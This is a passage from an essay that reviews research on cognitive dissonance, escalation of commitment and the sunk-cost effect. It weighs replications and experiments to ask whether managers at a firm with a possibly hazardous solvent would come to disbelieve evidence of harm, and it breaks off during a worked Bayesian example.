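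The critics have a point about the midpoint of the scale, but it only helps them if freedom affects attitudes through a threshold. If more freedom meant more attitude change, a two-point gap in felt freedom among nearly 2,800 students should have produced some difference in attitudes. If any moderate sense of freedom is enough, the theory could still hold, but almost any employee who could in principle resign would then count as free, and the condition would no longer distinguish between managers.

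Earlier experiments are weak evidence against the replication's result. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 that had participants write essays and varied how much choice they had. These experiments averaged about 17 people per group, and the largest averaged 70. Detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology takes about 86 per group. None of the researchers had registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance, so unsuccessful experiments may have gone unpublished.

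### The flying-saucer group

Festinger's theory also owes much of its fame to a study done outside the laboratory. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, told her followers that a flood would come on December 21 and that flying saucers would rescue them. Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under false pretences. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) they reported that when the saucers did not come, the committed members believed more firmly and began to seek converts, which they had hardly done before. People who apply dissonance theory to firms often have this story in mind.

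*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) compares *When Prophecy Fails* with the researchers' notes, which had recently become available in Festinger's archive. The notes and magazines from the time show that Martin and her followers recruited for months before the prophesied date. Charles Laughead, a physician in the group, sent announcements to editors, and the researchers' notes describe a "vigorous attempt" to win over some visiting teenagers. After the date passed, the group broke up. Within a year Martin told the editor of a flying-saucer magazine that she had never really expected a physical rescue, and the 24 volumes of her teachings that her later followers compiled do not defend the prophecy.

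The observers also shaped what they recorded. Martin's followers revered one of them, Riecken, as "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, Riecken walked out and asked Laughead for help with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had "cut every bridge" and "can't afford to doubt". His reply very clearly shows belief sustained by past sacrifice, but he was responding to a researcher's plea for reassurance. Martin wrote her message explaining why the flood had been called off only after Riecken came back and announced that his faith had returned.

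Defenders of the theory answer that it never predicted that belief would always intensify, or that the effect would last long. A rejoinder in *Cognitive dissonance and journalism* points out that the 1956 book set five conditions. These include a commitment that is hard to undo and the company of fellow believers, and a board that has built a factory would meet both. Another is evidence so plain that the believer has to recognize it, and a single statistical study of the solvent would not meet that condition. Kelly concedes that members kept some faith for a few days, and that Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in messages from space. But on his account, the book is no longer evidence that people hold on to a specific belief after events have plainly refuted it. Researchers who watched other failed prophecies, among Pentecostals and a Baha'i group, generally did not find the surge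 in conviction and recruiting either.

### Conscripts and fraternity members

Dissonance theory also predicts that people who suffer to join a group will value it more, to justify the suffering. Aronson and Mills reported this effect in 1959 among students who went through an embarrassing initiation. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a preprint written in response to the replication, reviews evidence from real institutions, including quasi-experimental studies that compared conscripts with similar people who did not have to serve, and studies that followed fraternity members over time. Conscription did not produce attitudes that would justify having served, and harsher hazing was not associated with greater solidarity.

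The conscription evidence is hard to use against the version of the theory that most researchers held before 2024. A conscript has nothing to justify under that version, because the law put him in the army. His case does count against the broader claim that burdensome conduct changes belief whether or not a person chose it. Hazing is a fairer test, because fraternity members chose to join. Neither case closely resembles a factory, where the managers spent other people's money and suffered nothing while doing so.

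### What carries over to firms

Several claims about managers assume that dissonance depends on having been free to refuse. One is that a scientist who volunteers to defend the solvent will come to believe the defense more readily than a colleague who is ordered to write it. Another, from the "aversive consequences" version of the theory, is that managers feel discomfort only over harm they freely caused. The largest test of whether freedom to refuse matters found no effect, so neither claim should be given much weight in explaining what a firm's managers believe. Staw's idea that people defend decisions for which they were personally responsible is similar, but it has been tested in separate experiments.

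Vaidis and his colleagues did not vary payment, so their result does not test the prediction that a well-paid executive can deny a hazard while still knowing it exists. The evidence for that prediction still comes from Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment with 60 men and from later experiments with small groups.

The effect of arguing a case doesn't depend on having chosen to argue it. Employees who spend their days writing reasons why the solvent is safe may gradually move towards believing them, even if a lawyer assigned the work. The laboratory effect was small, however. Students who argued for higher fees still strongly opposed them, at 2.6 on a scale of nine, when researchers asked them minutes later. A manager may write such arguments for years, which could strengthen or weaken the effect, and the experiment doesn't show which. If self-persuasion is the explanation, the $240 million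 plays no part in the change, and staff at a public relations agency with no stake in the factory would change their beliefs just as much.

The blind-choice experiments suggest that approving a product makes people like it slightly more. But none of the experiments in this section studied people who had spent money they could not get back, and none asked participants to estimate a danger to someone else.

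## Laboratory experiments on escalation of commitment

In an escalation experiment, participants read about a company, commit some of its money, learn how the investment turned out and decide what to do next. The money is nearly always imaginary and the participants are usually students, but the researcher can vary who made the first decision, how much it cost and how it turned out.

### Staw's two divisions

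In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play an executive at a company with falling earnings. The directors had decided to spend another $10 million on research and development, all of it in either the consumer products division or the industrial products division. The students saw ten years of sales and earnings for each. Half of them chose the division themselves, and the other half read that someone else had chosen it.

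The scenario then moved forward five years. Some students learned that the division with the extra money had returned to profit while the other's losses had grown, and the rest learned the opposite. The company now had another $20 million to invest, and the students could split it between the divisions as they liked.

*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that the 119 students who had made the first choice gave their division 64.8 percent of the new money (about $13.0 million) if it had done badly and 46.0 percent (about $9.2 million) if it had done well. The gap was smaller among students who had inherited the choice. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification.

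The 46 percent is odd because it means students whose division had recovered gave more than half the money to the other one. The struggling division got more money whether or not the student had picked it. Some students may have thought the weaker division needed the money more. That can't be the whole explanation, since students who had inherited the choice could have reasoned the same way and their gap was smaller. But the possibility makes it hard to call the behavior an error. As Armstrong and his co-authors point out, the case doesn't include what another dollar would earn in either division, so a student could defend any split. Staw's students couldn't know whether withdrawal had the better prospects, so reinvesting wasn't clearly escalation.

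### Attempts to repeat the result

Several teams have rerun Staw's case and found little or no escalation. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, used only the condition in which Staw's effect had been strongest, where people chose the division themselves and it did badly. Their 96 participants gave that division 46 percent of the new money. People who tend to dwell on threats cut its funding, while people who tend to push threats out of mind didn't escalate either, and split the money about evenly.

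Armstrong and colleagues obtained the original materials from Staw and changed the investment from research to advertising or product design. All 365 participants made the first choice themselves. In five of seven comparisons, people gave their division less money after bad results than after good ones, and none of the differences in the other direction was statistically significant.

| | Participants who made the first choice | Share reinvested after bad results | Share reinvested after good results |
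| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staw | 119 | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Singer and Singer | 96 | 46% | not tested |
| Armstrong and colleagues (average of seven comparisons) | 365 | 54.1% | 55.2% |

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, used Staw's research-spending scenario and all four of his conditions, translated into Polish. They analyzed 365 people. Participants gave more to a division that had done well than to one that had done badly, the reverse of what Staw's responsible students did. Whether participants had made the first choice themselves had no significant effect (p = 0.83), and the effect of bad news did not differ significantly between those who had made that choice and those who had inherited it (p = 0.70). Only 11 percent divided the money equally, so most people weren't simply choosing the middle of the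 scale.

This replication has weaknesses. The team recruited people online and by word of mouth and did not check whether they had understood the case, though it dropped anyone who finished in under 200 seconds. It also left out a step in which Staw's responsible students wrote down the reasons for their first choice. Writing down reasons might commit people to a choice, but Armstrong's participants did so and didn't escalate either. The switch to advertising can't explain Armstrong's result if Białek's participants, who were deciding about research, behaved much the same way.

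Two later replication attempts are more favorable to Staw. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt published two experiments in 2022 on whether changing the decision maker reduces escalation. FORRT's online catalogue of replications, in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, classes the outcome as mixed based on the abstract, which reports no evidence of "temporal stability" in the first experiment. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose hypotheses and analyses the researchers registered in advance, reports partial support for Staw's findings on responsibility.

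Researchers have also found the effect with other materials. Białek and colleagues mention a 1994 study that found it in simulated managerial decisions and a 2017 study that found it among German participants but not Chinese ones. In a test with 257 undergraduates, *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) found that responsibility and bad results both add to escalation, but that it can occur without either. The responsibility effect probably exists in some settings, but it is much less dependable than its place in management textbooks implies. It is therefore a weak basis for assuming that the executive who approved the solvent factory must be more attached to it than her successor.

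Timing may explain some of the disagreement. McCain (1986), in *Continuing Investment Under Conditions of Failure*, argues that people escalate early in an investment and tend to cut back later. Armstrong's team tested a related idea by labeling the same figures as quarterly results for some participants and annual results for others. People reinvested more after bad news in only two comparisons, both of them quarterly. This fits the idea that people persist while it is too soon to judge, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If the idea is right, it matters for slow-acting hazards. An advertising campaign shows its results within months, but liver disease may take years to appear, and for most of that time a manager at a solvent maker could say in good faith that it was too early to tell.

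### Ski trips, theater tickets and a radar-blank plane

Staw's students all committed the same amount, so his experiment can't show whether the size of the investment matters. Arkes and Blumer (1985) studied that directly in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*. In their simplest scenario, a person has paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin, expects to enjoy Wisconsin more, and then notices that the trips are on the same weekend. He can't return or sell either ticket. The money is gone whichever trip he takes, so he should go to Wisconsin, but 33 of 61 students chose Michigan.

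They also ran a field experiment at a university theater. The ticket seller charged people $15 (the normal price), $13, or $8 for a season ticket, in random order. Over the first five plays, those who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 for the $13 and $8 groups. Over the last five plays, the groups hardly differed. The experiment involved real money, but it was small, with 17 to 19 people in each group, and the early difference was statistically significant at the usual threshold only because they used a one-tailed test.

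A third scenario is closer to a firm's position. The president of an airline company has spent $10 million on a plane that radar can't detect. The project is 90 percent complete when another firm starts selling a plane that also evades radar and is faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last 10 percent of the funds. A different group read that no work had begun and that an employee had suggested spending $1 million on such a plane. Only 10 of those 60 agreed. The students who read about the unfinished plane also rated its chance of financial success somewhat higher, so the sunk cost may affect beliefs as well as spending.

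Arkes and Blumer offer two explanations. One is that people don't want to appear wasteful, and abandoning the plane would mean admitting that the first $10 million was wasted. The other comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory of risky choice, in which people judge results as gains or losses from a starting point. Besides loss aversion, the theory assumes that each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before.

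Suppose, for illustration, that a gain of x million dollars feels like √x and a loss of x million feels like −2√x. Someone offers the solvent manager an even chance of winning or losing $100 million. If he starts from zero, winning feels like 10 and losing feels like −20, for an average of −5, so he refuses. But if he still counts from the day before the firm built the factory, he is already $240 million down, which feels like −31.0. The bet would take him to a loss of $140 million (−23.7) or $340 million (−36.9), for an average of −30.3. That is slightly better than −31.0, so he accepts a gamble he would have refused before the loss.

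Neither explanation requires an executive to have made the original decision. Arkes and Blumer found only moderate support for the idea that personal involvement strengthens the sunk-cost effect, and students who had taken economics courses showed the effect as much as others. A new chief executive could therefore be reluctant to abandon a factory that a predecessor had invested in. Białek and colleagues describe a finding of this kind, in which people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake because someone else had spent time and money on it.

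### Money spent or work completed

The airline scenario, like many early experiments, does not separate the effect of money spent from the effect of being close to completion. One group of students had $10 million already invested and a plane nearly ready, and the other group had neither. The first group may have wanted to finish the plane regardless of what it had cost. Howard Garland reported in 1990 that people's willingness to fund a project rose linearly with the share of the budget already spent, but in most projects that share also closely tracks the share of the work completed.

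Garland and Donald Conlon separated the effect of money already spent from the effect of being close to completion in five experiments, published in 1993 and 1998. They described projects that were either nearly finished or barely begun, and independently varied whether the company had spent a little or a lot. In all five experiments, participants were much more willing to continue a project that was nearly finished, while the amount spent had almost no effect. Some of what researchers had called a sunk-cost effect was therefore due to how close the project was to completion.

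Preferring to finish a project is often sensible, because the remaining cost can be small compared with what the project will bring in. That reasoning doesn't apply to the airline scenario, because the company would have to spend $1 million in both versions and the rival's plane is better. Still, students may have thought a plane that was 90 percent built was more likely to fly.

For a firm with a dangerous product, the completion effect and the sunk-cost effect would matter at different times. The solvent factory is already running, so a completion effect would apply only to the $100 million extension. That effect would be strongest in the last months before a product's launch, when the project is nearly finished and warnings arrive from the laboratory. A sunk-cost effect would continue for years after the launch. Arkes and Blumer's experiment with theatergoers suggests that it may fade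 with time, but the theatergoers had paid only $15, and the result may not hold for an investment of $240 million.

### Average effects

Across about a hundred samples gathered between 1976 and 2013, the average effect of money already spent was 0.50 standard deviations, which is moderate by the standards of psychology. The average was 0.58 for decisions about using something already paid for, such as the ski trip, and 0.44 for decisions about putting more money into a project. This difference could be due to chance. As time passes after the payment, the effect shrinks in decisions about use but seems to grow in decisions about further investment.

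These averages have serious limitations. The individual results vary far more than chance would produce, so 0.50 may describe hardly any particular situation. The figures for projects mix the effect of money with other pressures, including nearness to completion. Only three samples of project decisions came from non-students with a lot of experience of economic decisions. The average excludes Armstrong's seven comparisons, most of which were opposite to the theory's prediction, because nobody could convert them to the common scale. Small experiments that found no effect may also have gone unpublished.

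Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) noted in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* that after more than 35 years of research, hardly anyone had systematically compared the many proposed causes of escalation. They used meta-analysis to test the rival theories against each other. Białek and colleagues accept that the published record, which Sleesman and others reviewed again in 2018, contains many escalation effects, but they want large replications before anyone relies on it. That seems right, since a meta-analysis is only as sound as the experiments in it, and the founding experiment has replicated poorly.

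### Spending that makes people stop

Some experiments have found the opposite of a sunk-cost effect. *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants made an initial investment and then decided whether to invest more, with real money at stake. The larger the first investment, the less likely they were to continue. But participants showed the usual sunk-cost bias when the researchers gave them hypothetical scenarios.

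Negrini and colleagues suggest that risk aversion could explain this if people treat the experiment as a separate pot of money, because those who have lost much of the pot may want to protect the rest. The researchers think loss aversion could also explain it. This complicates the prospect-theory account, in which loss aversion helps keep people investing. Whether a past loss makes people bolder or more cautious seems to depend on details that the theory doesn't specify in advance, such as whether the next investment could win everything back.

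Experts may also behave differently. Garland, Sandefur and Rogers (1990), in *De-Escalation of Commitment in Oil Exploration*, gave petroleum geologists scenarios in which a company had drilled between one and four dry wells. The more dry wells there were, the less willing the geologists were to drill another. A dry well is a sunk cost, but it is also evidence that the field holds no oil, which geologists know how to interpret. The result shows that clear bad news can outweigh any effect of past spending when the person deciding understands the news, but it does not rule out such an effect.

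Each new study that finds liver disease among solvent users is like another dry well. A toxicologist at the firm might draw the conclusion as readily as the geologists did, while a sales director might not see why the third study matters more than the first. But the geologists had no financial reason to disbelieve their bad news, because dry wells also hurt the company's profits. The solvent studies report harm to people outside the firm, and the firm could lose a profitable factory if it believed them.

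In one half of Negrini's experiment, participants had their own cash at stake, and in the other they answered hypothetical questions. Managers' decisions fall somewhere between the two, because the stakes are real but most of the money belongs to shareholders. The results don't show which half managers' behavior would resemble more.

### Why responsibility might matter

When experiments do find a responsibility effect, self-justification isn't the only explanation. Brockner (1992), in *The Escalation of Commitment to a Failing Course of Action*, concluded that people escalate at least partly because they are unwilling to admit that earlier spending was in vain. Brockner also reviewed alternative explanations, some of which would replace self-justification altogether.

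Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2009 that people who made the first choice simply like the option they chose. Suppose half of all students prefer the consumer division and half the industrial one, and that all students give $12 million of the $20 million to the division they prefer, regardless of who made the first choice. Students who made the choice themselves will all give $12 million to the division they chose. Students who inherited the choice will prefer the chosen division only half the time, so they will give it $10 million on average. The experimenter will see a $2 million responsibility effect even though no student was trying to justify the first choice.

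Chen and Risen's objection to the appliance experiments rests on similar reasoning, since in both cases a free choice sorts people by what they already preferred. Researchers can correct for this by asking people who inherit a decision which option they would have picked, then comparing those who agree with the decision to those who made it. When Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues did this, the two groups persisted about equally.

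However, preference alone can't explain Staw's full pattern. It would have led the responsible students to favor the division they had chosen after good news as well as bad, but after good news they gave it less than half the funds. Preference also doesn't rule out self-justification in people whose reputations, unlike the students', are at stake. But if preference contributes to escalation, a board that replaces the executive who approved the solvent with a colleague who supported her at the time may gain nothing.

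People may also escalate because others reward persistence. In *Staying the Course*, Charles Dorison, Christopher Umphres and Jennifer Lerner ran three experiments with 3,888 participants and found that observers placed more trust in people who kept to a failing course than in people who abandoned it. An observer may reason that someone who honors a costly commitment will also keep a promise. If so, a manager who reinvests to save face may be judging her audience correctly. Staw had already described the causes of escalation as complex and often conflicting in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (1981).

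The three explanations make different predictions about people who differ in only one respect.

| Explanation | Someone who inherited a decision she agreed with | Someone whose second decision nobody else will see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-justification | Reinvests less than the person who made it | Still reinvests, to justify the choice to herself |
| Preference for the first choice | Reinvests as much as the person who made it | Still reinvests |
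| Social reward | Reinvests less, if observers judge only her own consistency | Has no reason to reinvest |

Evidence on people's feelings gives self-justification some support. People who made the first decision show more signs of dissonance after bad news than people who didn't, and those signs are a fairly good predictor of how much they reinvest. But Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, in a review of earlier experiments, list a 2006 finding that people in a bad mood escalated less, and only if they had been responsible for the first decision. If reinvesting were the main way to relieve discomfort, uneasy people who had made the decision should have reinvested more. They may have found it easier to relieve the discomfort by abandoning the investment, which Festinger's theory also allows.

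The trust experiments are also hard to apply to a hazardous product because their observers had no reason to fear the decision maker's persistence. Investors and employees might well admire an executive who stands by the solvent despite criticism, but users who had heard about the liver study would probably think better of one who withdrew it. The reputational pressure on the executive therefore depends on whose opinion she cares about.

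### Managers with a history, and managers in groups

Most escalation experiments present participants with a single project and no history of earlier ones. In *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) ran two experiments with a total of 302 innovation managers to see how an earlier mistake on one project affects decisions on the next. The mistake was either continuing to fund a project that failed or dropping one that later turned out to be promising.

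The researchers expected managers to avoid repeating a past mistake, whether persisting too long or quitting too early, but found that this depends on the manager's temperament. Having persisted too long made managers expect to regret persisting again, which reduced escalation among those who were not much concerned with duty and avoiding losses. Having quit too early made managers expect to regret quitting, which increased escalation among those who were strongly oriented towards gains and ideals. Firmly establishing effects that appear only in some temperaments takes more than 302 people, so the details could change. The general idea is plausible, and it implies that if the solvent firm's chief executive once withdrew a product over a health scare that proved false, she will be slower to withdraw this one, whatever the firm has spent on it.

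Nickel and colleagues review several experiments on goals and teams. In two experiments from 2024 with 208 people, participants escalated most when they had set the goal themselves, less when someone had assigned it and least when they had inherited it. Responsibility did not explain the pattern, so the results fit the preference account better than Staw's.

Working in a group doesn't reliably protect against escalation. In a 2019 simulation with 66 teams, hope within a team increased escalation more than fear reduced it. In a 2022 study of entrepreneurs, a team's recommendation made people more likely to persist with losing projects, especially experienced entrepreneurs. The first result recalls Bénabou's model, in which colleagues' hopes can make denial attractive. However, the teams may have had some reason to be hopeful, and the experiments measured what people did with a project, not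 whether they had suppressed bad news about it.

Nearly all of this research took place outside working companies. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon took advice drawn from student experiments, tested it in a functioning organization and could confirm only some of it. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the same team found no escalation in a study of selling expenses and thought this might be because the participants, who all came from one organization, were used to making that kind of decision. Experienced product managers may likewise be less prone to escalation than students, but few of them will have had to decide what to do about a product that may be killing people.

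### When the loss falls on someone else

In Staw's case, a division is losing money, and a student who reinvests is trying to solve that problem. Because more money might fix it, an experiment like this can't show whether people would also invest more in a product whose harm grows with its sales.

These experiments also leave out any conflict between the firm's interests and other people's. The airline president who finishes an inferior plane wastes his own company's money, and nobody gets hurt. Białek and colleagues mention one case in which someone else bears the consequences. Doctors keep giving a patient a treatment that isn't working, although they wouldn't start it for another patient with the same symptoms. This suggests that past effort can influence decisions about other people's health. But a doctor who persists is trying to help the patient, and may find stopping a treatment harder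 than never starting it, regardless of the effort already made.

Finally, Staw measured how students split $20 million between two divisions, not what they believed. A student may back the failing division because he expects it to recover, because he wants to look consistent or because he thinks it needs the cash, and Staw's data don't show which reason applied.

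## Experiments on how commitment changes estimates of risk

Some researchers ask participants to estimate a failing project's prospects as well as decide on its funding, to find out whether people keep funding it because they expect it to recover. In Arkes and Blumer's airline scenario, students gave the plane a 41 percent chance of financial success if the company had already spent $10 million on it, and 34 percent if no work had begun. The gap is small, and it doesn't show whether optimism led students to continue or whether they decided to continue and then looked for a reason.

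### Optimism as a cause or a consequence

Arkes and Hutzel (2000), in *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, ran two experiments to test whether past spending makes people continue a project by making them more optimistic about it. In the first, 148 students read a version of the airline scenario. Half were also told that the marketing department, whose forecasts had been very accurate in the past, gave the plane only a 34 percent chance of success. If optimism causes the sunk cost effect, fixing the estimate should remove it.

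| | $10 million spent: chose to invest | $10 million spent: average estimate | Nothing spent: chose to invest | Nothing spent: average estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No forecast | 24 of 37 | 38% | 7 of 36 | 30% |
| Forecast of 34% | 26 of 37 | 37% | 11 of 38 | 35% |

Students who saw the forecast mostly accepted it, and past spending had no significant effect on their estimates. Yet 70 percent were willing to invest when money had already been spent, compared with 29 percent when it had not. Past spending can therefore make people more willing to invest without making them more optimistic, so a solvent manager who fully accepts the liver study might still keep the factory open.

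Arkes and Hutzel infer that correcting people's estimates is unlikely to make them stop investing. Their example is a 1981 debate in the US Congress about an expensive, unfinished waterway intended largely for shipping coal. Senator Percy of Illinois told the Senate that no coal company had shown any interest in using it, but his amendment to end the funding failed. The example is weak because senators may have had other reasons to support the project, such as jobs in their states.

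In the second experiment, the company had spent either 10 or 90 percent of its research money, and students estimated the plane's chances either before or after deciding whether to spend the rest. Among the 230 students in the analysis, estimates averaged 50 percent when made before the decision and 57 percent when made after it. Arkes and Hutzel concluded that people first decide to continue and then raise their estimate to justify the decision.

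One problem with this conclusion is that the effect of the order didn't differ significantly between the students who invested and the 122 of 230 who refused. If those who refused had been justifying their decision, they should have lowered their estimates after making it. Past spending also had no effect on estimates for a fully funded plane, which students gave a 68 percent chance of success if the company had already spent most of the money and 69 percent if it had spent little. Past spending raised only their estimates for a plane that got no more funds, which is reasonable because a nearly built plane has better prospects than one barely begun. The experiment gives some evidence that deciding changes estimates, but little evidence that sunk cost does.

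Keil, Tan and colleagues (2000), in *A Cross-Cultural Study on Escalation of Commitment Behavior in Software Projects*, ran matching laboratory experiments in Finland, the Netherlands and Singapore. The level of sunk cost and the risk participants saw in a troubled project both helped predict whether they would continue it. This fits Arkes and Hutzel's first experiment, since past spending seems to affect the decision separately from what people think of the project's chances. Participants more inclined to take risks also saw less risk in the project, especially in Singapore.

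That last result complicates any comparison between a firm's managers and outsiders. People who like risk may be more likely to join a risky venture, and their estimates of the risk may have been low all along. Arkes and Hutzel cite a 1988 survey of about 3,000 new business owners, a third of whom were completely certain their business would succeed. The poorly prepared owners were as confident as the well prepared ones. The owners had typically invested about $20,000 by then, but a survey taken after the investment can't show that investing made them confident.

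### Searching for evidence and judging it

Managers seldom have a single trusted probability like the marketing department's. The solvent manager has a hospital study, a consultant's criticism of it and perhaps some tests of his own. He could be biased in choosing which reports to read or in judging them.

Festinger predicted that people who have made a decision will look for support for it. In a 1987 experiment by Conlon and Parks, participants who were responsible for a failed investment preferred reports about the project's past, which appeared to confirm the prediction. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (2012), point out that the experiment had only 12 people in each group. The most popular report also explained why earlier projects had succeeded or failed, which anyone deciding whether to reinvest would want to know.

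They ran four experiments of their own with students in Germany, all based on Staw's two-division case. The first three tested how people search.

- In the first, students chose between reports that defended the original investment and reports that criticized it. Of those responsible for a failure, 39 percent chose a supportive report, compared with 46 percent of the other students.
- In the second, 204 students who had received bad news could read up to six of twelve expert reports, half of them in favor of reinvesting. To make the responsible students feel more exposed, the researchers told them that their photographs and decisions would appear in a conference presentation. Students read 5.8 reports on average and divided them almost evenly between the two sides, whether or not they had made the first decision.
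- In the third, 164 students chose four of eight reports, and again those who had made the first decision searched no differently from those who had inherited it.

The students did show a bias in how they judged what they read. In the third and fourth experiments, they rated each report's credibility and relevance and its author's expertise from 0 to 10. Schultze and his co-authors compared these ratings with those of neutral readers, who had no decision to make. In the table, a positive score means that a group's ratings favoured reinvestment more than the neutral readers' ratings did.

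| | Lean in ratings | Amount reinvested, out of €20 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third experiment, made the first decision | +0.40 | €11.5 million |
| Third experiment, inherited it | −0.01 | €8.7 million |
| Fourth experiment, made the first decision | +0.17 | €10.1 million |
| Fourth experiment, inherited it | −0.31 | €7.7 million |

The groups differed by less than half a point in both experiments, or about 0.4 standard deviations. Controlling for the ratings reduced the statistical link between responsibility and reinvestment by about a third in the third experiment and nearly two-fifths in the fourth. Biased judgment of the reports therefore explained less than half of the responsibility effect.

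The ratings may not even have caused that third, since a student who already intended to reinvest could have rated the reports to fit that decision. The fourth experiment partly addressed this by making some reports strong and others plainly weak. Students reinvested €9.8 million on average when the favorable reports were strong and €7.5 million when they were weak, so the reports influenced their decisions. But the researchers varied the quality of the reports, not the bias in people's judgment of them, so the evidence that the bias itself increases investment is still only correlational.

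The fourth experiment also leaves unclear who was biased. The responsible students' ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the neutral readers, while students who had inherited the decision leaned significantly towards withdrawal. Schultze and his co-authors suspect that the neutral readers were a slightly unfair baseline, because they had thought the unfavorable reports a little better. If the baseline was fair, the students who inherited the decision were too harsh. When a firm's managers and its critics disagree about a hazard, we can't tell from the disagreement alone which side has misjudged it.

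According to earlier research that Schultze and his co-authors cite, people pay more attention to an argument that conflicts with their view and so find more weaknesses in it. A manager at a solvent maker may be right that a hospital's study didn't ask solvent users how much they drank, but never look for comparable faults in a consultant's report that supports his view. His files would then contain a balanced set of studies and accurate criticism even though his conclusion was biased, so such files don't show that the firm weighed the risk fairly.

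In *The impact of biased information and corresponding meta-information on escalating commitment*, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2015) left participants in no doubt that their expert advisers were trying to manipulate them. Participants relied on the advice less but couldn't ignore it completely. A manager who hired the consultant to attack the liver study may likewise find the resulting report somewhat reassuring, even knowing why it was written.

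### Managers who keep a first impression

People can misread evidence even when they have no decision of their own to defend. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, tested this with 142 people, about two-thirds MBA students and the rest midlevel managers. Participants read about a company considering spending $2.5 million to launch an emissions-control valve for large trucks, and they saw an analyst's favorable forecast.

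Some participants decided on the valve's launch themselves, took charge of the product and stood to gain a promotion if it succeeded. Others gave their opinion of the valve anonymously, learned that their boss had made the decision, and spent the next two years on a different project. All participants then learned that the valve had won a smaller market share than expected because of a production problem that nobody could correct, and that the analyst now expected the company to earn less by continuing than by selling the equipment.

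Unlike Staw's students, these participants had figures showing that withdrawal was better. Even so, 68 of the 130 who had favored or would have favored the launch chose to continue. Twenty academic experts saw the financial figures from an earlier version of the case, and all of them chose to stop.

It is reasonable to give a first impression some weight even after two bad years, because the original forecast contained information. Biyalogorsky and his co-authors therefore looked for effects of the first impression beyond what sensible updating would allow, and found three. People who had been more optimistic about the valve overall judged its disappointing market share more favorably. People gave a factor less importance when the news about it was worse than they had expected, and more when it was better. They also counted their original optimism again when forming an overall view, although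 it had already influenced their view of the separate factors.

A manager who thinks highly of the solvent could do the same. He might regard 10 deaths per 100,000 users as only slightly worse than 5, decide that user studies matter less than animal tests, and reassure himself that the solvent has always been a sound product.

Participants distorted the evidence in much the same way whether or not they had made the first decision, so the distortion doesn't depend on having made it. Biyalogorsky and his co-authors also doubt that involvement is a major cause of escalation, but their data support this less well. Participants who had launched the valve were more likely to continue. Once the analysis accounted for everyone's updated beliefs, this difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12), but its estimated size had hardly fallen and still implied more than double the odds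 of continuing. With 126 people in that analysis, the study can't rule out a substantial effect of responsibility. The researchers also acknowledge that even the less involved participants had thought hard about the launch.

In Schultze's experiments, unlike the valve study, responsibility affected how people judged reports. The difference may be that Schultze's students who inherited the decision had no earlier opinion of the division, while the less involved participants in the valve study had already formed a favorable view. Both results make sense if the bias comes from liking the product beforehand, as Schulz-Hardt's preference account of escalation implies. An executive recruited from elsewhere might then judge the liver study more fairly than a colleague who already admired the solvent.

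### Debaters who come to believe their side

Some employees have to defend a product in public whatever they first thought of it. Observing them can't show whether the job changes their beliefs, because people who trust the product may be more willing to take the job. Debating competitions avoid this problem, since the organizers assign each team a side at random shortly before the debate.

*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied experienced debaters at international competitions and rewarded them for reporting their beliefs truthfully. The debaters' factual beliefs moved towards the side they had to argue, and they became more confident in that side's position. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of argument with the other side and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger. The debaters probably believed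 what they reported, since misreporting would have cost them money.

A related laboratory experiment suggests that people may persuade themselves of a claim partly because believing it helps them sell it. According to a 2020 post by the researchers on Imperfect Cognitions, a blog about irrational belief, participants took an intellectual test and then bet on how well they had done. Those who learned they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well became more confident that they had. Raising participants' confidence also made them more persuasive.

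Festinger's theory predicts that a well-paid executive can deny a hazard and still know better, but a later experiment weakens that prediction. The men in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment earned twenty dollars just by telling a lie. In the later experiment, people could earn money by convincing someone, and that prospect made them believe their own claims more. A solvent executive whose bonus depends on reassuring regulators is closer to the second case, so high pay may not keep her from believing her own arguments.

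Debaters differ from company spokespeople in ways that could make the effect on spokespeople either larger or smaller. Debaters know their side was assigned at random, argue it only briefly, and face an opponent who is trying to refute them. A spokesperson may defend the same product for ten years among colleagues who agree. Unlike most debaters, spokespeople can also quit, so those who remain may be the ones who believed the product was safe from the start.

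### How a discount adds up over several studies

Most of these experiments give participants bad news only once, while evidence about a hazard can accumulate over many years. A numerical example shows what happens when someone gives each new piece of evidence too little weight.

Suppose the solvent manager and an outside epidemiologist both start by thinking there is a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the solvent causes the extra liver deaths. Independent studies then find more deaths among users, and each finding is four times as likely if the solvent is harmful as if it is harmless. The epidemiologist follows Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising a probability in light of evidence, and multiplies her odds by four after each study.

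The manager gives each study half its proper weight, so two studies change his odds as much as one should. One study should multiply the odds by four, so he multiplies his by two each time (2 × 2 = 4). After the first study, the epidemiologist's odds are 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or 31 percent. The manager's odds are 2 to 9, a probability of 2/11, or 18 percent.

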